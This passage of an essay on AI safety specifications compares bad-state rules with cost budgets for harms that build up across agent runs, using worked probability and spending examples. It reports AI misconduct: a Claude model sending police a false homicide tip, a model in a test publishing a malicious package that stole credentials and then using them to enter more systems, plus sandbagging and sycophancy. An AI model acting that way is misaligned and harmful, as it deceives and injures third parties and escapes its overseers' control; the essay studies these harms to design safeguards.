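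The order of events matters under this hypothesis, so a simple sum would not capture it. Suppose a society can withstand any shock of up to 100 units, and each shock of 10 units or more permanently lowers that limit by 10. Eight shocks of 10 lower the limit to 20, and a shock of 25 then causes collapse. If the shock of 25 comes first, the society survives all nine, even though the total is still 105.

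A verifier can model this by adding the current limit to the state and making "collapsed" the bad state. Kasirzadeh also allows for partial recoveries, which would raise the limit again. A state variable for resilience can represent a recovery, unlike a running total of costs that are never negative.

Some philosophers define the worst outcomes to exclude accumulation. Kasirzadeh quotes Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, as taking catastrophe to mean "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". A bad-state rule suits such outcomes because no later run could make up for human extinction. The rule also doesn't require anyone to decide how many dollars equal a death, or whether losing everyone is a thousand or a million times worse than losing a city. Even under the accumulative hypothesis, the process ends in an irreversible collapse, which a specification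 could name as a bad state.

This argument is convincing for the final outcome but much weaker as a guide to what an agent may do day to day. To apply the rule to an accumulative collapse, the verifier would need a model of how each small act of manipulation or each lost job weakens institutions, and nobody has one. A budget on the smaller harms is cruder, but a company can at least count some of those harms.

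The probability of even a single irreversible event builds up over runs. Suppose each run causes the event with probability one in a billion. Ten thousand runs a day for ten years make 36.5 million runs, so the total probability is at most 3.65 per cent by the union bound. To keep that bound below 1 per cent, the company would need a probability of less than about 2.7 in 10 billion per run. A bad-state rule for a whole deployment therefore needs a budget for the total probability across runs.

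### Tests for choosing a definition

Five questions help a company decide which definition a particular harm needs.

**Can one act do the whole harm?** If so, a bad-state rule is the natural choice, because a budget would add nothing to it.

Some harms add up across runs and copies, and others mostly don't. Two payments of 1,000 dollars cost twice as much as one, but publishing the same password twice is little worse than publishing it once. If small harms add up, a rule that covers only large single losses will miss them. If each harm makes the next one worse, the specification has to include how much earlier harms have weakened whatever is at risk, as in the example of the nine shocks.

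A company can tolerate and repair some reversible failures, but it has to prevent irreversible ones. Anthropic's risk report analyses the two kinds of threat separately and classifies "diffuse sandbagging" as reversible. A model is sandbagging when it deliberately does worse work than it could. When sandbagging is spread over many tasks, the harm can become serious only by accumulating.

A running total can stop an agent only if the cost of each action is added before the next one. In July 2026, a Claude model submitted a false tip about a homicide through a Philadelphia police website. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, at least 68 days later. An agent that runs 10,000 times a day would complete 680,000 more runs in 68 days.

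A cap on each agent limits the combined cost of $n$ agents to $n$ times the cap, even if they all fail together, but that total can still be too high. Ten thousand agents with a cap of 100,000 dollars each could cause a billion dollars of damage, the figure California's law uses for a single incident. Keeping the total lower requires someone who can see every agent's costs and stop all the agents.

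The answers for three cases are:

| Test | Credential leak | Purchasing agent | Small errors across a million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can one act do the whole harm? | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Does the harm add up? | Hardly, for the same credentials | Yes | Yes, if it has a common unit |
| Can it be undone? | No, but new passwords limit it | Often, by returning goods | Partly, if the company can find the users |
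| Is it visible in time? | Often not | Yes, at each payment | Usually only through audits |
| Who holds the total? | Nobody needs to | The company | The provider of the model |
| Suitable definition | Bad state | Budget for all agents together | Budget for the whole deployment |

Virtualization Review (2026) reports a similar credential leak during a test of Claude Mythos 5. The model published a malicious software package, believing that its surroundings were simulated. A security company's scanner ran the package, which sent the company's credentials to a collection point that the model had set up. The model then used them to enter more of the company's systems. PyPI, the public library that hosted the package, removed it automatically, but removal can't retrieve credentials that have already been sent. Any damage would appear in a running total only after the leak, so the rule has to forbid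 the leak itself.

The company must still set the limit for all its runs combined. The maintenance agent with a 1 in 51 chance of leaking credentials on each job has an even chance of at least one leak in 35 independent jobs. Giving each copy its own credentials, with access only to what it needs, also reduces the harm from any one leak.

The purchasing agent's spending can be added up exactly, and every payment is visible. Suppose a company has 200 such agents and caps each at 5,000 dollars. If they all read the same false price list, they can spend a million dollars in a day without any of them exceeding its cap. A shared account with a limit of 200,000 dollars prevents this, whether or not their mistakes are related. The company may also want a bad-state rule for purchases that are unacceptable at any price, such as those from a supplier under sanctions.

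Small errors across many users are the hardest case. Suppose an assistant helps a million people with their taxes, and each person has a 2 per cent chance of an error that costs 30 dollars. No single conversation comes near a catastrophe. The expected total is 600,000 dollars, and if the errors are independent, the actual total will almost certainly be within 20,000 dollars of that. Now suppose the errors have a shared cause, a 2 per cent chance that the model has misread a rule that affects everyone. Each user faces the same risk, but the total is either nothing or 30 million dollars.

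Neither a user nor a monitor that checks one conversation at a time can detect this, but the provider can have experts audit a random sample of conversations. If the errors are independent, 2,000 conversations are enough to estimate a 2 per cent error rate to within about 0.6 percentage points, which puts the total between about 420,000 and 780,000 dollars. If everyone is affected, auditors will find the error even in a small sample, provided they don't misread the rule in the same way. The provider can then compare the estimate with a budget for the whole deployment and correct the model before the next million people use it.

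This kind of audit works because tax errors can be measured in money. Gray Swan also tests for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, and gives Gemini 4 Hydrogen a rate of 17.0 per cent. Over a million conversations, that rate might harm people's judgement seriously or very little, and there is no agreed unit for measuring the total harm. The provider can limit the number of sycophantic answers, but it can't yet calculate how many would amount to a catastrophe.
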